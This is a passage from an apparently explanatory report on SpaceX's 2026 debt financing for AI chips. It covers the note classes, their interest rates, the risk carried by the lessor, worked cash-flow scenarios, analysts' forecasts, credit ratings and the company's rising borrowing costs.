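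The deal covers only part of the plan for 2027. At the equipment costs estimated earlier, $47.3 billion would equip 1.3 to 2.7 GW, and SpaceX would still have to pay for the buildings and power. According to The Vanguard USA's *Musk* (2026), Musk called the deal "not a major factor" in the fourth quarter of 2026 because the chips arrive later. He also said that SpaceX can repay most of the debt early, which would let it refinance if interest rates fall.

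### Who loses if a customer leaves

SpaceX bears the first loss. Its lease is a "hell-or-high-water" agreement, so it must pay for the full five years even if the chips break, become obsolete or stand idle. But its large customers are committed for only a few months.

Investors in the notes lose money only if SpaceX stops paying rent. Holders of the subordinated notes would lose money first, because senior noteholders have first claim on whatever money is left. The lenders could take back the chips and sell them, but SpaceX would be most likely to default after a collapse in demand for AI computing, when used chips would fetch little.

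Some lenders worried that SpaceX might send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them. They asked for a clause forbidding this, but it is unclear whether the final documents include one, according to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*. SpaceX has said it plans to use these chips on Earth.

### The November bond sale

On 17 November, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX might start selling about $4 billion of bonds that week as part of the chip financing, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus* (2026). Investors bought $6 billion of notes in the sale two days later, in addition to about $26 billion that others had already agreed to buy, according to El Balad's *أيلون ماسك يقترض 40 مليار دولار لشراء رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The rest of the $44 billion is probably the bank loan and some smaller classes of notes.

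| Notes | Amount | Yearly interest | Final repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A-2 (senior) | $4.4 billion | 7.67% | 2031 |
| Class A-3 (senior) | $25.2 billion | 8.26% | 2033 |
| Class B (subordinated) | $2.6 billion | 8.76% | 2033 |

TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* gives a rate of 8.36% for Class B. The table instead uses the rate from *SpaceX Anleihe*, which is exactly half a percentage point above the Class A-3 rate.

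These rates are high for debt with such good ratings. The average yield on high-grade American bonds was 5.95% on the day of the sale. SpaceX's own bonds due in 2031 yielded about 7.2%, even though they have no collateral and Moody's rates SpaceX one step lower than the senior notes. Borrowing the whole $44 billion at 7.2% would have saved SpaceX about $1.2 billion in interest over the five years, but it probably could not have done so, since a sale of that size would have pushed up the rate and might have threatened its credit rating.

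Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights attributed the high rate partly to losses on the bonds SpaceX sold in June, which made investors wary of another deal. He also cited the deal's complicated structure and doubts about how long the chips will last and what they will be worth. Buyers evidently found the price attractive, because the Class A-3 notes soon traded above face value, at times as high as 101%.

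### How much the business can fund itself

In the week of the sale, Johnsen told a conference that "a large portion" of SpaceX's expansion would be "just funded by the business itself". He said new deals often pay for themselves in under a year, so SpaceX needs to cover a gap of only a few months. It could narrow the gap by handling customer deposits and supplier payments better. Asianet Newsable's account also lists borrowing through existing debt facilities as a source of money.

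As a simplified example, suppose SpaceX installs 100,000 chips for $7.8 billion, including their share of the building and power supply. A customer pays roughly Google's price, or $840 million a month, and running costs are $190 million a month, leaving $650 million. The chips start earning revenue three months after delivery, and the customer pays at the end of each month.

If SpaceX pays for everything on delivery, it needs $7.8 billion upfront and recovers it after 15 months. If the customer instead pays the last three months' rent in advance, as a $2.5 billion deposit, and suppliers accept half their payment on delivery and half six months later, SpaceX needs only $1.4 billion at the start. By the end of the sixth month, it has earned $1.95 billion after running costs, but it owes suppliers the second payment of $3.9 billion. Its cash need then peaks at $3.35 billion, less than half the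 original $7.8 billion.

| What happens | Most cash needed at once | Money back after |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX pays for everything on delivery | $7.8 billion | 15 months |
| Deposit, and half the bill six months late | $3.35 billion | 12 months |
| The same terms, but chips start three months late | $5.3 billion | 15 months |
| Chips start late, and the customer cancels and takes back its deposit | $7.8 billion | 43 months |

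In the last case, SpaceX finds a new customer after nine months, at half the rent and without a deposit. The payback period nearly triples because running costs stay the same while the rent halves.

Leasing the chips would reduce the initial cost further. If outside investors bought $5 billion of equipment for this block, SpaceX would need $2.8 billion for the rest, and its first quarterly lease payment would be about $350 million. At Google's price, the block would earn $1.95 billion a quarter after running costs. At half that price, it would earn $690 million, still enough to cover the lease payment. At 25% of Google's price, it would earn $60 million, and SpaceX would need another source for the remaining $290 million of the payment.

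Deposits and late payments only change when cash comes in or goes out. The company still has to pay its suppliers, and a customer that has paid for its last three months in advance will pay nothing during those months. A company that keeps starting larger blocks can use new deposits to pay old bills, but when growth stops, it has no new deposits to cover the bills still due. Neither method had helped SpaceX much in the first half of 2026, when it was reducing its unpaid supplier bills.

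In the fourth quarter, the "large portion" of capex covered by operating cash flow will probably be less than half. If monthly revenue rises steadily to $8.3 billion in December, the quarter's total will be about $21.5 billion, $7 billion more than in the third. If 78 cents of each additional dollar of revenue becomes cash, as the AI segment's recent results suggest, operating cash flow would be about $15 billion. That would cover around 40% of the planned capex, leaving $20 billion to $25 billion to come from reserves of about $90 billion. The shortfall could be larger because SpaceX expects its gross margin to fall.

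By the same method, the revenue forecast for early 2027 implies operating cash flow of about $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year, which is a fifth to a third of the cost of 10 GW. That share would grow as new computers brought in revenue, provided they did so on schedule and rents did not fall much.

### Analysts' forecasts and the credit ratings

Analysts expect SpaceX to borrow far more. Gerut reports that their average forecasts show capex rising from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and debt reaching $350 billion in 2029. The analysts made these forecasts before the October call, and SpaceX's own plans for 2026 already exceed the $70 billion. Some of the spending would go to businesses other than AI, including $22.8 billion of capex for the Connectivity segment in 2028.

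After SpaceX's August results, analysts raised their estimates of its AI capital spending by 55% for the third quarter and 39% for the full year, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026).

The forecast of $350 billion in debt does not necessarily contradict Johnsen. SpaceX had about $39 billion of debt and leases in September, so it would have to add about $311 billion to reach that total. If capex averaged $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, the new debt would cover about half of it, and the business could fund much of the rest. But interest on $350 billion at 7.2% would be $25 billion a year, more than twice SpaceX's annualized third-quarter operating income. Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months, though on an optimistic view it could fund itself by 2028.

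SpaceX's credit ratings depend mainly on its older businesses. In June, S&P rated the company BBB, Fitch BBB+ and Moody's Baa1, which is equivalent to BBB+. All three gave it a stable outlook, meaning they did not expect to change the rating soon, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. S&P said the AI business could have "massive capital investment needs" and had no clear way to make money, and Moody's said the AI build-out was holding its rating down, according to Cloonan's *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say*. Moody's also saw renting out computers as an advantage because it gives SpaceX another source of revenue. The AI segment has since reported its first profit.

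S&P expected SpaceX's adjusted debt to stay below twice its yearly earnings. At that ratio, $350 billion of debt would require earnings of more than $175 billion a year. SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA in the third quarter was equivalent to $35 billion a year, although S&P calculates both debt and earnings in its own way. SpaceX's BBB rating is the second-lowest investment-grade rating, so a two-notch downgrade would take it below investment grade.

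### Borrowing costs after the fall in AI shares

Borrowing became much more expensive for SpaceX during the autumn of 2026, and the fall in AI shares was one of several causes. The yield on its 2031 bonds rose from 5.35% in June to about 5.9% in August and 7.2% on 19 November. Its longest bonds dropped from about 90 cents on the dollar in August to 85 cents by early October, before most of the fall in share prices. Investors were already worried about SpaceX's rising debt and heavy spending.

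General interest rates were also high, with the ten-year US Treasury bond yielding about 5.06% on 1 December. Large AI companies had also sold $232 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first eleven months of 2026, according to JPMorgan figures in *SpaceX Anleihe*, and Wells Fargo warned in November that this borrowing was starting to strain demand. High-grade American companies still paid less than one percentage point above Treasuries on average, but the gap between what the riskiest and safest industries paid was the widest since 2016.

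A lower share price also makes it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money by selling shares. To raise $10 billion, it would have had to sell about 44 million shares at June's peak of $225.64, compared with about 78 million at the 20 November price of $127.79.

SpaceX's smaller competitors pay much more to borrow. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded 16.57% on 1 December, more than twice the yield on SpaceX's bonds due the same year. Still, Musk's claim that lenders had almost stopped financing such companies seems too strong. CoreWeave was arranging a $4.3 billion loan backed by chips and tied to a contract with Meta. A person familiar with the deal told CNBC that lenders had offered far more than the company needed.
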